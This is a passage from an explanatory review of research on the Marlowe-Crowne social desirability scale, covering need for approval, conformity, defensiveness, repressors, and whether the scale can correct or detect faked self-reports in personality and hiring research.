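Franzen and Mader also used the Martin-Larsen Approval Motivation Scale, a questionnaire meant to measure approval seeking more directly. It did not predict conformity in the whole sample. Women with higher scores conformed slightly more, and the difference between women and men was significant (p = .04). Strickland and Crowne's participants were all women, so the two results partly agree. However, Franzen and Mader examined many traits, so one result just below the 5% level is weak support.

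The shorter questionnaire probably doesn't explain why the Marlowe-Crowne scale failed. By the Spearman-Brown formula, cutting the scale from 33 items to ten would lower a reliability of .88 to about .69. This would reduce a correlation of .40 to about .35, or one of .26 to about .23. With 202 people, any simple correlation above about .14 is significant, so the study should probably have detected either one.

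A more serious limitation is that Franzen and Mader entered the Marlowe-Crowne scale into a regression with other measures, including self-esteem and the Martin-Larsen scale. A regression estimates the effect of each measure while holding the others constant. If need for approval affects conformity, and the Martin-Larsen scale also measures that need, including it could have reduced the estimated effect of the Marlowe-Crowne scale. The result shows that the Marlowe-Crowne scale added little to the other measures, but not how strongly it would have correlated with conformity by itself.

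Franzen and Mader also cite an experiment by Kosloff and colleagues in which 102 female students publicly rated how funny some unfunny cartoons were. Those who conformed most tended to be agreeable, conscientious and emotionally stable. Ruth fits this description, and the finding suggests that even a reliable link between Marlowe-Crowne scores and conformity would not prove that high scorers need approval. In the Bern study, however, neither agreeableness nor conscientiousness predicted conformity.

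### Public agreement and private opinion

A person can conform without changing their mind. According to the textbook chapter *How Others Influence Our Behavior*, Asch always wondered whether participants who gave wrong answers knew they were wrong, or whether group pressure had changed what they saw. Franzen and Mader's participants also answered political questions in front of the group. When the confederates favored more liberties for citizens, 81% of participants agreed, compared with 33% when the confederates opposed them. Few people could have reversed their politics in a few seconds, so much of this difference probably reflected public agreement without private change.

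A need for approval leads most directly to public agreement. If Helen's professor argues for longer school terms and asks what she thinks, she can get all the approval available by saying she agrees. Believing the argument would bring her no more, unless she expects the professor to question her closely or has trouble pretending. On an anonymous survey a month later, she may well write that terms are long enough.

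Briñol and Petty, in *Individual Differences in Attitude Change*, explain how a wish for approval could also lead people to sincerely change their private opinions. It might lead them to think of arguments for the side others favor, or to trust a thought more because others share it. When people give a message little thought, the same wish might make them rely on social cues.

But the wish for approval can also make people resist persuasion. Briñol and Petty point out that someone may defend an opinion because they think defending it will make them attractive to others. If Helen's friends all oppose longer terms, her need for approval gives her a reason to argue with the professor, or at least to keep her opinion once she has left the room. A researcher who doesn't know whose approval she wants most can use the theory to explain either result afterwards, but not to predict which one will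 occur.

Earlier research gave some reason to expect high scorers to be easy to persuade. Brown cites 1959 work by Linton and Graham, in which people who changed their opinions tended to have submissive attitudes toward authority, and mentions evidence that easily influenced people have low self-esteem.

*Effect of situational and personality variables on improvisation and attitude change* (1966) reports the opposite result from an experiment in which people made a speech against their own view. The researchers varied how much choice the speakers had and used five levels of reinforcement afterwards. They measured the speakers' need for approval and self-esteem, and checked for attitude change immediately and two weeks later. People with a low need for approval changed more on both occasions, and those who also had high self-esteem changed the most.

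The researchers based part of their explanation on cognitive dissonance, a theory the psychologist Leon Festinger proposed in 1957. According to this theory, people feel uncomfortable when two of their beliefs conflict, and they try to remove the conflict. Someone who has just argued for a position they reject can remove the conflict by moving closer to that position. A speaker with a strong need for approval may feel less conflict, because they can already explain the speech well as an attempt to please the experimenter.

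The speakers' behavior fits this account in one respect. Those with a high need for approval strongly tended to improvise, so they seem to have put effort into the performance. But improvising was unrelated to attitude change. They did what the experimenter had asked, but their opinions changed less as a result than those of people who cared less about approval.

The amount of choice people had about making the speech had no significant overall effect on their attitudes, although dissonance should be greatest when people choose to speak, since those who had no choice can blame the experimenter. The reinforcement had no significant overall effect either. If approval after the speech was a reward for taking the new position, more approval might have been expected to produce more change, at least among those who wanted it most.

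A wish for approval may also have affected the attitude measurements. A person who reports a new opinion right after making one speech can look fickle. Speakers who wanted the researchers to think well of them might therefore have reported their old opinion even if the speech had partly convinced them. The two-week delay does not rule this out, because someone who wanted to seem consistent the first time would probably want to the second time too.

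## From seeking approval to avoiding disapproval, 1963 to 1991

Patients in psychotherapy have to talk about faults and worries that high scorers on the Marlowe-Crowne scale tend to deny. In a 1963 study of 85 psychiatric outpatients, Strickland and Crowne found that high scorers left therapy earlier than low scorers. Therapists rated 30 of the patients and judged the high scorers more defensive, meaning more prone to protect a fragile self-regard by avoiding or denying unfavorable information about themselves.

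Strickland and Crowne predicted that high scorers would leave therapy early. As Barry explains, they reasoned that these patients would want to keep the therapist's approval and would fear losing it by revealing something demeaning. A wish for approval alone does not clearly predict early departure, because therapists usually welcome openness and a patient could earn their approval by coming every week and talking frankly. The prediction therefore also depends on what high scorers expect to happen if others see them as they are.

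Alternatively, patients with mild problems might describe themselves favorably because the description is accurate, and leave therapy because they feel better. The therapists' ratings give some evidence against this. *Client's Need for Approval as a Factor Affecting Process and Outcome* (Hampton, 1968) reports that therapists tended to rate high scorers as less improved, but the correlation of −.35 was not significant for 30 patients (95% confidence interval −.63 to .01). Hampton also gives −.35 as the correlation between patients' scores and how much their therapists liked them, so one of the two figures may be a mistake.

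The ratings may also have reflected the therapists' feelings about their patients. Therapists who liked a patient more tended to report more improvement (r = .40), and a therapist whose patient has quit therapy might well call that patient defensive.

### Therapy at a student counseling center

Hampton reports that in 1964 Lamb and Fretz repeated the finding about early departure, and that the content of their interviews suggested high scorers were more defensive. Hampton's own study, at Michigan State University, had different results. It compared 12 students with high Marlowe-Crowne scores and 14 with low scores, all in counseling for personal problems. Raters listened to recorded sessions and rated from 0 to 9 how deeply each student explored their own feelings.

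High scorers averaged 4.90 and low scorers 5.36. The difference was in the predicted direction and amounted to about half a standard deviation, but it was not significant. With groups this small, a true difference of that size would reach significance only about one time in three. The therapists' ratings support the prediction less. They rated defensiveness as high in 3 of 9 high scorers and 4 of 12 low scorers, one third of each group.

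Hampton had trouble finding high scorers who would take part, and many students declined. The most defensive people may have refused to let anyone record their therapy. Few of the students were severely disturbed, and they were also younger than Strickland and Crowne's patients, whose average age was about 34.

Hampton suggested another explanation, that high scorers may have given up their defenses because they saw that their therapists approved of self-exploration. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to test, because high scorers who hide their faults count as protecting themselves from disapproval and those who reveal them count as seeking approval. A researcher needs to say beforehand which to expect.

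Hampton also asked students in a psychology class where they would go if they developed emotional problems. He predicted that high scorers would be reluctant to seek help. Instead, the 26 students who said they would see a counselor or psychologist averaged 14.65 on the Marlowe-Crowne scale, compared with 11.18 for the 28 who said they would go nowhere. Hampton pointed out that "to a psychologist" is the answer most likely to please a psychologist. The students who actually came for counseling scored about the same as the class, so high scorers may have been more willing to say they would seek help but no more likely to do so.

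### Two motives that often predict the same behavior

Wanting approval and fearing disapproval lead to the same behavior in many situations. A student who agrees with a unanimous group escapes its ridicule and may also gain its approval. The conformity experiments therefore could not show which motive mattered more to high scorers.

Seeking approval and avoiding disapproval can lead to different choices when a person must risk disapproval to win approval. Suppose that Helen and another student, Nora, can either lead a seminar discussion or take notes. The leader is equally likely to be praised or criticized, and nobody comments on the notes. Helen cares more about praise, which she values at 6 points, than about criticism, which she values at −3. Leading is worth 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 points to her on average, so she volunteers. Nora values praise at 3 points and criticism at −6. Leading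 is worth −1.5 points to her on average, so she takes notes.

In 1967 Efran and Boylin offered people a similar choice. According to Barry, high scorers on the Marlowe-Crowne scale preferred a less prominent part in a group discussion, even though it gave them little chance of winning approval.

High scorers were also cautious in games. In studies from the early 1960s, Barthel found that they set themselves goals they were likely to reach, particularly when the situation threatened their self-esteem. He called this "defensive rigidity", and Barry traces Crowne and Marlowe's first mention of defensiveness to their comments on Barthel's findings. Two later studies also found cautious goal-setting. An easy goal protects a player from failure but earns little admiration, so someone who mainly wanted praise should sometimes try a harder one.

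Some psychologists concluded that the need for approval was an unnecessary explanation. Jacobson and Ford argued in 1966 that people who seek approval should be alert to subtle cues about what their culture values, but high scorers were no more sensitive to such cues than other people. Jacobson and Ford agreed that high scorers were concerned with evaluation, but thought their orientation was "away rather than toward".

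Ford and Hersen (1967) studied how people respond to personal failure, using pictures of frustrating situations to test whether they tend to blame themselves or something else. After failing, high scorers blamed themselves less. They may have thought admitting fault was the quickest way to lose respect, but it's hard to know what they thought would impress the researchers. Taking the blame can also make a person seem modest and mature, so a wish for approval might have led to more self-blame instead.

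Other results suggest that high scorers do care about an audience. In a 1967 study by Nicholson, they were more sensitive to feedback when the researcher announced it publicly. If they were only protecting their own opinion of themselves, private criticism should have hurt about as much as public criticism.

"Avoiding disapproval" can mean that a person fears being thought badly of by others or fears thinking badly of themselves. Newberry made a similar distinction in 1967, after finding that high scorers among introductory psychology students were not especially defensive on several other tests. According to Hampton, Newberry proposed that some high scorers cannot admit their deficiencies even to themselves, while others present themselves favorably to get the experimenter's approval. The same person might do either, depending on the situation.

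Barry tried to determine whether high scorers seek approval or avoid disapproval by timing people's answers in a concept-learning task. If high scorers were drawn toward approval, those who received approving feedback should have answered faster than those who received neutral feedback. The comparison failed because Barry could not establish a neutral condition. He concluded that the scale measures some kind of dependence on evaluation, but he could not say whether it involves approach or avoidance.

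### Cheating and two ways of looking good

Researchers can also compare the motives by studying cheating, which can either add to a success or hide a failure. A student who wants praise has a reason to cheat even when doing well, because a better result would bring more admiration, while a student who fears disapproval has much less reason to cheat after passing.

In 1970, Jacobson, Berger and Millham studied cheating among people who were failing at a task, and in 1974 Millham compared cheating after failure and after success. High scorers were more inclined to cheat when they faced failure, which fits a fear of disapproval. But someone who wants praise will also cheat when failing, so researchers can distinguish the two motives only by whether people cheat after success.

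Millham also divided socially desirable answers into two kinds. Reid, in *Attribution and denial in socially desirable responding*, defines attribution as claiming positive qualities and denial as rejecting negative ones. On the Marlowe-Crowne scale, marking "I'm always willing to admit it when I make a mistake" true is attribution, and marking "I like to gossip at times" false is denial. A person might claim a virtue to head off criticism, so attribution and denial may not correspond exactly to seeking approval and avoiding disapproval.

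A respondent's total score does not show how much each kind of answer contributed. Two students could both score 18, one by claiming 14 good qualities and denying four bad ones, and the other by claiming five and denying 13. If the two kinds have different causes, researchers should score them separately.

Most questionnaires make it hard to tell attribution and denial apart from acquiescence, because people claim good qualities by answering "true" and deny bad ones by answering "false". To address this, Reid wrote negated versions of 20 statements from a self-deception scale for a 1988 study of 137 people, so that they could deny a fault by agreeing that they did not have it.

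In Reid's illustration, "I am a saint" and "I am not a saint" belonged to one group of related answers, and "I am a sinner" and "I am not a sinner" to another. The answers grouped by whether a statement concerned a good or a bad quality, regardless of whether it was flattering as a whole. This distinction was important for self-deception but not for impression management, in which claims of good qualities and denials of bad ones went together.

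Paulhus had already disputed Millham's division in 1984. In *Two-component models of socially desirable responding*, he found that a split between self-deception and impression management fitted the data better. Reid's results suggest that both distinctions are useful, at least for answers that respondents themselves believe.

In 1977 Berger, Levin, Jacobson and Millham compared how strongly high scorers on the Marlowe-Crowne scale wanted to gain approval and to avoid disapproval. They concluded that avoiding disapproval was the stronger motive. This agrees with the cautious goal-setting and the choice of minor roles in discussions. It is harder to reconcile with Hampton's students who said they would see a psychologist, although they too may have been avoiding an answer that would look bad.

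### Asking about approval directly

If high scorers are mainly avoiding disapproval, researchers need another way to find people who actively seek approval. They can ask people directly with the *Martin-Larsen approval motivation scale* (1977), which has 20 statements about approval seeking. Respondents indicate how far they agree with each statement instead of marking it true or false. Its developers also wanted to examine how approval seeking relates to aggression and to social cost, meaning what a person stands to lose socially by acting in a certain way.

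A person who admits that she depends on encouragement loses a point on the Marlowe-Crowne scale, but the same kind of answer raises her score on a direct measure of approval seeking. A person who is ashamed to admit this dependence scores high on the Marlowe-Crowne scale and low on the direct measure.

The correlation between the scales therefore depends on which kind of person is more common in the sample. It could be close to zero or even negative, although both scales were meant to measure approval motivation. If it were, researchers could not use the two scales interchangeably or treat a high Marlowe-Crowne score as a sign of approval seeking that people readily admit. The Marlowe-Crowne scale could still be related to approval, because people who hide a need for approval may still have one.

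Direct questions work only if people know that they seek approval and are willing to say so, and someone eager to make a good impression may deny it. The Marlowe-Crowne scale avoids this problem by measuring the motive indirectly, but neither questionnaire predicted conformity well in Franzen and Mader's experiment.

### Crowne's revised theory

Crowne changed his interpretation as the evidence accumulated. In his 1979 book *The Experimental Study of Personality*, he put more weight on avoiding disapproval as an explanation for high scores. In 1983 he wrote that the scale appeared to measure both "approval dependence and defensiveness". He described high scorers as cautious people who tend to repress hostility and who protect themselves when they expect a threat to their self-esteem.

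Looking back in 1991, Crowne said that such a favorable self-description had to imply more than a simple need for approval. He thought it implied vulnerable self-esteem and repressive defenses, which keep unwelcome thoughts and feelings out of awareness. On this account, high scorers are trying both to impress a researcher and to protect themselves from what they might otherwise have to admit.

Several earlier results fit the revised theory. Barry describes a 1962 study in which Tutko gave people in an institution projective tests, where they responded freely to inkblots, pictures or unfinished sentences. High scorers gave constricted and unproductive responses when the instructions were stressful. Thaw and Efran found in 1967 that approval-oriented people were seen by their peers as socially defensive. In 1968, Schill and Althoff found that people with both high Marlowe-Crowne scores and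 a repressive style on another questionnaire needed sexual sentences to be louder to make them out.

Embarrassment could also explain the last result. A person who hears a sexual sentence faintly may be unsure what it was and prefer not to repeat a guess to the experimenter. That would raise the measured threshold even if the person's hearing and awareness were normal. To show that people keep something from themselves, researchers need a measure that depends less on what participants are willing to say.

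### Repressors

Some people who report little anxiety may be calm, while others may be anxious and deny it. *Low-anxious, high-anxious, and repressive coping styles* (Weinberger, Schwartz and Davidson, 1979) studied such people by measuring bodily reactions. Most people cannot easily control reactions such as heart rate and sweating.

Weinberger and colleagues used two questionnaires to divide people who reported little anxiety into two groups. All had low scores on the Taylor Manifest Anxiety Scale, which asks people about their usual anxiety. Those who also scored low on the Marlowe-Crowne scale counted as truly low-anxious, and those who scored high on it counted as "repressors". A third group reported moderately high anxiety.

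Forty male college students completed a phrase association task while the researchers recorded three bodily signs of stress: heart rate, forehead muscle tension, and spontaneous changes in the skin's electrical resistance, which falls when people sweat. The researchers also measured how quickly the students responded, how far they avoided the content of the phrases, and how much interference their speech showed.

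The repressors were significantly more stressed than the low-anxious students on all six measures, although they claimed to be less anxious. The students who admitted to anxiety showed a different pattern, which suggested an intermediate level of stress.

This is stronger evidence than another questionnaire could provide. If all the repressors had been as calm as they said, like Ruth, their bodies should have reacted much like those of the low-anxious students. Some may have been calm, but enough must have been under stress to raise the group's average. The agreement of six measures also makes a chance result less likely, though not by as much as six separate experiments would, because all six measures came from the same students.

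The groups were small. If each had about 13 students, two groups would have to differ by about 0.8 standard deviations for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. Small studies that reach significance tend to overestimate the true difference, so a larger study might well find a smaller difference. The result also applies only to high scorers who report little anxiety, and only to young men doing one kind of task.

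The repressors' answers did not match their bodily reactions, and there are several possible reasons. People in this group may sincerely believe that they are calm while their hearts race, may know that they are nervous and hide it from the researcher, or may deny being anxious out of habit. The name "repressor" therefore assumes an explanation that the measurements do not establish.

Changing the audience can help to distinguish them. *Repressive coping and verbal-autonomic response dissociation* (1992) reports that repressors' heart rates rose more than their reported distress only in a public condition. This suggests that being observed matters, and it does not fit a fixed habit like Paul's very well.

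Weinberger and colleagues combined Marlowe-Crowne scores with anxiety scores to identify people they wanted to study, while other researchers used the same combination to exclude such people from their samples. Boor and Schill expected students with low anxiety to do better on a test of matching digits with symbols. According to Barry, they found a significant advantage in their 1967 study only after excluding low-anxious students with high Marlowe-Crowne scores. The exclusion made sense if those students were concealing their anxiety, but it meant the result applied only to less defensive students.

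By 1991 Crowne objected to this kind of exclusion because he thought it "simply biases our samples". He also thought researchers who used the scale to correct other measures were pursuing "a chimera". They hoped to find the real person by removing the effect of how people evaluate themselves, but Crowne regarded self-evaluation as part of the person. If Nora's reluctance to admit weakness also affects which goals she sets and how long she stays in therapy, a researcher who subtracts it from her answers loses information about her.

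## Whether the scales catch false self-descriptions, 1964 to 2019

Crowne regarded self-evaluation as part of the person, but most researchers treated it as a source of error. They either discarded the respondents with the highest social desirability scores or adjusted everyone's answers to account for their scores. According to Perinelli and Gremigni, until the 1980s psychologists mostly regarded high scorers as likely fakers and doubted the validity of any questionnaire that correlated significantly with a social desirability scale.

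These practices make sense only if high scorers describe themselves less accurately than other people do. Researchers can check this by comparing self-descriptions with another person's report, but they first have to choose a scale, and the scales don't all measure the same thing.

### Two kinds of flattering answer

In 1964 the psychologist Jerry Wiggins found that the social desirability scales then in use fell along two dimensions, which he called Alpha and Gamma. The labels do not describe what the dimensions mean. Edwards's scale belonged to Alpha, which helps explain why it correlated only .35 with the Marlowe-Crowne scale.

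In 1984 Paulhus reported two studies with a total of 511 undergraduates. A factor analysis of common scales, including the Marlowe-Crowne scale and the MMPI's Lie scale, produced two main dimensions. He interpreted one as self-deception, in which people believe what they say about themselves, and the other as impression management, in which they shape their answers for an audience. *Socially Desirable Responding* (He, van de Vijver and colleagues, 2015) summarizes later work as showing that the Marlowe-Crowne scale mainly reflects impression management. That fits the original theory of a need for approval better than Crowne's later view that high scorers also hide unwelcome facts from themselves.

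Paulhus later developed the Balanced Inventory of Desirable Responding (BIDR). As Hart, Ritchie and colleagues explain in *The Balanced Inventory of Desirable Responding Short Form (BIDR-16)*, the BIDR has 40 statements and gives separate scores for self-deceptive enhancement and impression management. The self-deceptive enhancement scale includes "My first impressions of people usually turn out to be right", and the impression management scale includes "I never swear".

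Respondents rate each statement from 1 to 7. In one common scoring method, only the two most extreme answers in the flattering direction earn a point, so rating "I never swear" a 7 earns a point but rating it a 5 does not. This is meant to count exaggeration and ignore mildly favorable answers, but a person who really never swears also gets the point. Calling a high score "impression management" therefore assumes a reason for the answers, much as calling someone a "repressor" does.

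Many researchers still use a single total score. Perinelli and Gremigni found that only 10 of the 35 clinical studies they reviewed separated the two components. Separating them can affect the result. In one of those studies, with 568 Canadian adults, people with higher impression management scores reported less drinking, but self-deceptive enhancement was unrelated to drinking.

He and colleagues found a different division when they gave 15 statements adapted from the Marlowe-Crowne scale to 3,471 university students in 20 countries. Nine described good qualities and six described bad ones. The answers formed one dimension for claiming virtues and another for denying faults, the same distinction that Millham had drawn in the 1970s and Paulhus had disputed. The pattern held in every country except Bulgaria, where the students came from a sports academy. Denial of faults varied more between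 countries than claims of virtue did, and it was stronger in less developed countries.

The two dimensions accounted for only 17% and 13% of the variation in answers. Acquiescence may also have helped separate them, because every statement was affirmative, with no negated versions like Reid's.

He and colleagues also made the statements simpler and less extreme. One became "I help others in trouble", which most people can say truthfully. The statement about finding it hard to work without encouragement became "I continue with my work if I am motivated", which is no longer about depending on other people. The results therefore apply only partly to the original scale.

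### How a correction should work

Suppose Paul and Ruth each rate their own patience at 9 out of 10. Paul's wife gives him a 4, and Ruth's husband gives her a 9. Paul and Ruth both score high on the Marlowe-Crowne scale, so a researcher who treats the scale as a measure of bias lowers both self-ratings. The correction moves Paul's rating closer to his wife's but Ruth's further from her husband's. Its effect on agreement across a whole sample depends on whether high scorers are mostly like Paul or mostly like Ruth.

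A partial correlation expresses this as a number. It estimates how closely two measurements would agree among people who all had the same score on a third. Let *a* be the correlation between self-ratings and spouses' ratings, *b* the correlation between the scale and self-ratings, and *c* the correlation between the scale and spouses' ratings. Then:

corrected agreement = (*a* − *bc*) / √[(1 − *b*²)(1 − *c*²)]

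Suppose self-ratings correlate .50 with spouses' ratings and .40 with the scale. If the scale measures only bias in self-ratings, it should be unrelated to spouses' ratings, so *c* is 0. The correction then raises the agreement from .50 to .50 / √.84, or .55, because it removes bias that affected only the self-ratings.

If the scale also correlates .30 with spouses' ratings, the numerator falls to .50 − .40 × .30 = .38 and the denominator is √(.84 × .91), or about .87. The corrected agreement is then .43. Here spouses also rate high scorers more favorably, and the correction has removed some of what the two ratings had in common.

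With these figures, the correction stops helping once the scale's correlation with spouses' ratings passes about .11. So a scale that measures mostly bias could still fail as a correction if it also measures a little of the real trait.

### Spouses' ratings

McCrae and Costa (1983), in *Social desirability scales*, compared the self-ratings of 215 people aged 27 to 89 with their spouses' ratings of them on traits related to neuroticism (a tendency to feel distress), extraversion, and openness to experience. Correcting the self-ratings with the Marlowe-Crowne scale and with another lie scale lowered the agreement in most cases.

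*Social Desirability in Spouse Ratings* (Vésteinsdóttir, Steingrimsdottir and colleagues, 2019) gives the clearest figures, which are for neuroticism. Self-ratings of neuroticism correlated .58 with spouses' ratings and −.49 with Marlowe-Crowne scores. If the scale had measured only bias in the self-ratings, correcting them for Marlowe-Crowne scores should have raised their correlation with spouses' ratings to .67, but the correction lowered it to .49.

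From the fall, we can work backward through the formula and estimate a correlation of about −.38 between people's Marlowe-Crowne scores and their spouses' ratings of their neuroticism, or about −.31 if McCrae and Costa adjusted only the self-ratings. High scorers thus seemed calmer to their spouses. McCrae and Costa concluded that the scale reflects real differences between people, and they questioned the widespread practice of correcting for social desirability. They later left such scales out of their own personality questionnaire.

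The results for the other two traits are less informative, because Marlowe-Crowne scores correlated only .15 with extraversion and −.13 with openness. A correction based on a correlation of .15 could at best raise an agreement of .50 to about .51, so it is not surprising that it failed to help. McCrae and Costa also acknowledged that their participants were volunteers who answered anonymously and had no particular reason to distort their answers.

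Other researchers have mostly found the same thing. Vésteinsdóttir and colleagues list seven more studies in which correcting for social desirability did not improve agreement with observers. But they dispute the conclusion, because spouses may flatter too. A woman who likes to look good may also like to have an admirable husband, and so describe him too favorably. If they both exaggerate his merits, their ratings of him will agree partly for that reason, and removing the exaggeration will lower the agreement.

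To test this, they studied 70 couples in Iceland who had lived together for at least a year. One partner in each couple described their own personality, and the other described it too. Both also answered the Marlowe-Crowne statements about themselves.

| Trait | Person's own Marlowe-Crowne score and self-rating | Spouse's Marlowe-Crowne score and rating of the person |
|---|---|---|
| Neuroticism | −.38 | −.27 |
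| Extraversion | .19 | .12 |
| Openness | .02 | .16 |
| Agreeableness | .48 | .24 |
| Conscientiousness | .29 | .33 |

Spouses who described themselves favorably also described their partners favorably, with significant correlations for neuroticism, agreeableness and conscientiousness. Vésteinsdóttir and colleagues argue that real personality cannot explain this, since one person's score does not measure another person's traits. But the same correlations would appear even if everyone answered accurately, provided that spouses have similar personalities, for example because even-tempered people tend to marry each other or make their partners calmer.

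Shared flattery is also a doubtful explanation for McCrae and Costa's result. It would mean that a woman's score predicts her husband's rating of her only because couples resemble each other in how much they flatter. The correlation between her score and his rating would then equal the correlation between the partners' scores multiplied by the correlation between his score and his rating. In the Icelandic sample, the correlation between a partner's score and his rating was −.27 for neuroticism. Even if all partners had identical scores, the product would be −.27, which is weaker than the −.31 to −.38 that McCrae and Costa's figures imply.

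The estimate of −.27 is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about −.48 to −.03. If the true value were near −.48, shared flattery could produce McCrae and Costa's result, but only if partners' scores correlated at least .65. Vésteinsdóttir and colleagues propose comparing couples in which both partners, one partner or neither scores high, but their sample was too small to do this. Correcting for both partners' scores should raise agreement when only one of them flatters.

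Researchers can check self-descriptions against physical measurements instead of reports from spouses, who may be biased, but the few such results in Perinelli and Gremigni's review do not settle whether the scales catch false answers. Among 38 women of normal weight, those with higher scores on a short form of the Marlowe-Crowne scale reported their food intake more accurately. In a study of 155 young adults, scores on a different social desirability scale predicted how far women misreported their weight, but not how far men did. Later researchers used drug tests and games played for money.

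### Job performance and the structure of personality

Employers have reason to worry about flattering answers, because an applicant who wants a job may claim to be punctual and calm whether or not it is true. If social desirability scales identify such applicants, correcting for the scores should make personality tests better at predicting who will do the job well.

Ones, Viswesvaran and Reiss (1996) combined the results of many earlier studies in a meta-analysis, *Role of social desirability in personality testing for personnel selection*. Social desirability scores did not predict job performance, success at school or harmful conduct at work. Removing the influence of these scores did not change the predictive value of personality tests. The scores were related to emotional stability and conscientiousness, which Ones and colleagues regarded as real differences between people.

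This shows that the correction is of little use to employers, but it is a weak test of what the scores mean. Suppose that a conscientiousness test correlates .20 with job performance and .20 with a social desirability scale. If the scale measures only bias and is unrelated to performance, the correction raises the test's correlation with performance from .200 to .204, a gain that would be very hard to detect. If high scorers on the social desirability scale are instead a little more conscientious, and this is the only reason they might do better work, their scores should correlate .20 × .20 = .04 with performance, which is also close to zero. Both explanations therefore predict roughly what Ones and colleagues found.

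Faking can also change who is hired while barely changing the correlation across all applicants. If an employer hires the best 10 of 200 applicants, a few successful fakers could take several of those places. Vésteinsdóttir and colleagues cite a 1998 study by Rosse and others as evidence that distorted answers do affect personnel assessment.

Ellingson, Smith and Sackett (2001), in *Investigating the Influence of Social Desirability on Personality Factor Structure*, looked for a different sign of bias. People who flatter themselves should claim many good qualities, including ones that have little to do with each other. If some people do this much more than others, traits such as calmness and diligence should appear more closely related than they are. Ellingson and colleagues analyzed four large data sets from different organizations, each with a different personality questionnaire, and found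 that social desirability made little difference to how the traits were related.

However, they used social desirability scores to decide who was flattering themselves. If the scores are poor at identifying such people, high scorers would have a normal pattern of traits even if flattery does distort the pattern. *The motivation and opportunity for socially desirable responding* avoids this difficulty by comparing real candidates who were competing for a job with others who were taking an assessment for their own development, 3,980 people in all. Average scores differed between the two groups, but the relations among the traits did not. It seems many people raise their answers somewhat when a job is at stake, without changing which traits go together.

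### Experiments on faking

To test whether a social desirability scale detects faking, researchers can ask some participants to present themselves as favorably as possible and others to answer honestly. They can then check whether the scale identifies the participants who were told to fake.

The scales are better at catching false self-descriptions than at correcting scores for them. Lambert, Arbuckle and Holden reported in 2016 that the Marlowe-Crowne scale identified fakers better than the BIDR's impression management scale did. *Detecting Faking on Self-Report Measures Using the Balanced Inventory of Desirable Responding* (2023) found that respondents were on average able to make themselves look good or bad, and that faking markedly changed the distribution of BIDR scores. Vésteinsdóttir and colleagues mention a 1997 experiment in which instructions to look good lowered the agreement between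 self-ratings and other people's ratings, so false answers can make a questionnaire less accurate.

The 2019 result from Bensch and colleagues conflicts with Lambert's. They asked whether faking is one uniform tendency that other measures can predict, and found that social desirability scores did little to predict it. This may be because people adapt their answers to a purpose. An applicant for a sales job may exaggerate their confidence and energy without claiming that they never gossip. *What if applicants fake their responses* (2025) similarly treats desirable responding as a reaction to a particular assessment, because social standards depend on the situation.

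Smith and Ellingson (2002), in *Substance versus style*, point out that most of the evidence that faking damages personality measures comes from experiments in which participants are told to fake, which exaggerate the problem. A participant with permission to lie may claim every virtue listed, while a real applicant has to worry about getting caught and may be honest about most things.

The proportion of fakers also differs between experiments and hiring. A cutoff score might flag 70% of fakers and 20% of honest people. In an experiment where 500 of 1,000 participants fake, it would flag 350 fakers and 100 honest people, so 78% of the people flagged would be faking. If only 100 of 1,000 job applicants fake, the same cutoff would flag 70 fakers and 180 honest applicants. Only 28% of those flagged would be faking, and an employer who rejected them all would reject mostly honest people.

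### Scores that change with the audience

Changing who will see the answers gives better evidence that the scales measure something about self-presentation. In a third study, with 100 participants, Paulhus compared scores under anonymous and public conditions. Scores on the scales most closely tied to impression management rose the most when people answered in public. Signing a form does not make people more patient or honest, so at least part of the rise must come from how they wanted to look. Paulhus recommended that researchers control for impression management but not for self-deception.

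A British survey in Perinelli and Gremigni's review provides similar evidence. It asked 392 adults about mental health, some in face-to-face interviews and others online. People with higher social desirability scores expressed more willingness to have social contact with people with mental health problems, but only in the face-to-face interviews. If high scorers were simply more tolerant, they should have expressed more willingness online too.

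Lönnqvist, Paunonen and colleagues (2007), in *Substance and style in socially desirable responding*, report two studies of 57 and 62 army officer trainees. The trainees completed desirability scales when they applied for officer training and again three years later, when they already had their places. They generally scored higher as applicants, but their ranking relative to one another was fairly stable.

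These findings are compatible because the average score can rise while people's ranking stays the same. If a competitive situation adds about four points to everyone's score, the scale responds to the situation but does not reveal who is lying. Someone who goes from 12 to 16 has exaggerated by four points, but still scores lower than a patient colleague whose honest score of 20 rises to 24. A correction based on the applicants' scores would reduce the honest part of the colleague's score along with the exaggeration.

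This may be why scores on the same scales can change with the audience and still fail to improve individual self-reports. To measure how much a particular person exaggerates, a researcher would need to know how that person answers when there is nothing to gain, which a single questionnaire does not show.

### What the failed corrections mean for the approval motive

In 2010 the psychologist Liad Uziel judged impression management scales against six criteria and concluded that the scales were unsatisfactory measures of response style. He proposed that they measure a form of self-control instead. His conclusion about response style is reasonable for ordinary surveys, where people have little to gain from lying, but it doesn't settle whether high scorers want approval.

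The spouse ratings are evidence mainly against the idea that most high scorers are like Paul, who flatters himself only on forms. They do not distinguish people like Ruth from people like Helen. If Helen wants her husband's good opinion, she may hold her temper at home and remember what he has told her about his day. He would then rate her as calm and considerate, and correcting for her Marlowe-Crowne score would lower the agreement between his ratings and her own, just as it would for Ruth and her husband.

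But these results weaken Crowne and Marlowe's original argument, which assumed that high scorers' answers were mostly false. If high scorers really are calmer and more conscientious than others, there is less need to explain their answers by a motive to deceive the researcher. The argument keeps some force because the spouses rated broad traits and not the 33 statements. A woman may be unusually calm and still exaggerate when she says that she has never intensely disliked anyone.

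The anonymous volunteers also provide little evidence of how a need for approval affects answers that someone important will read. The public-private comparisons are more relevant, but the average could rise because nearly everyone wants to look good in public. A need for approval is supposed to be stronger in some people than in others. If the Marlowe-Crowne scale measures it, people who score high in private should change their behavior more than low scorers do when they have an audience, and the change should extend to what they do as well as what they claim.

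## Self-control, honesty or need for approval: readings of the trait since 2010

Spouses tend to describe high scorers as calm, but this does not establish why high scorers behave that way. Uziel's 2010 review compared Crowne's explanation, that high scorers are defending a vulnerable self-esteem, with the explanation that they are well adjusted, in that they feel well and get along with people. Uziel judged that the evidence favored adjustment and renamed the trait "interpersonally oriented self-control", which people exert mainly in company.

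This interpretation drops the motive on which Crowne and Marlowe had built their theory. Uziel, quoted in *Substantive individual differences in social desirability* (Perinelli, 2026), attributed high scorers' appropriate behavior to "a self-regulatory capacity" and denied that it comes from depending on other people's approval. But people need a reason to use a capacity. For example, someone who is good at controlling her temper may do so at dinner because she wants the other guests to like her.

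In 2014 three other psychologists proposed that high scorers on the impression management scale are mostly honest and modest people. The table compares this account with the older ones. Some of the table's predictions are inferences, because the supporters of each account have not addressed every situation.

| Account | In public | In private | Under group pressure | After rejection |
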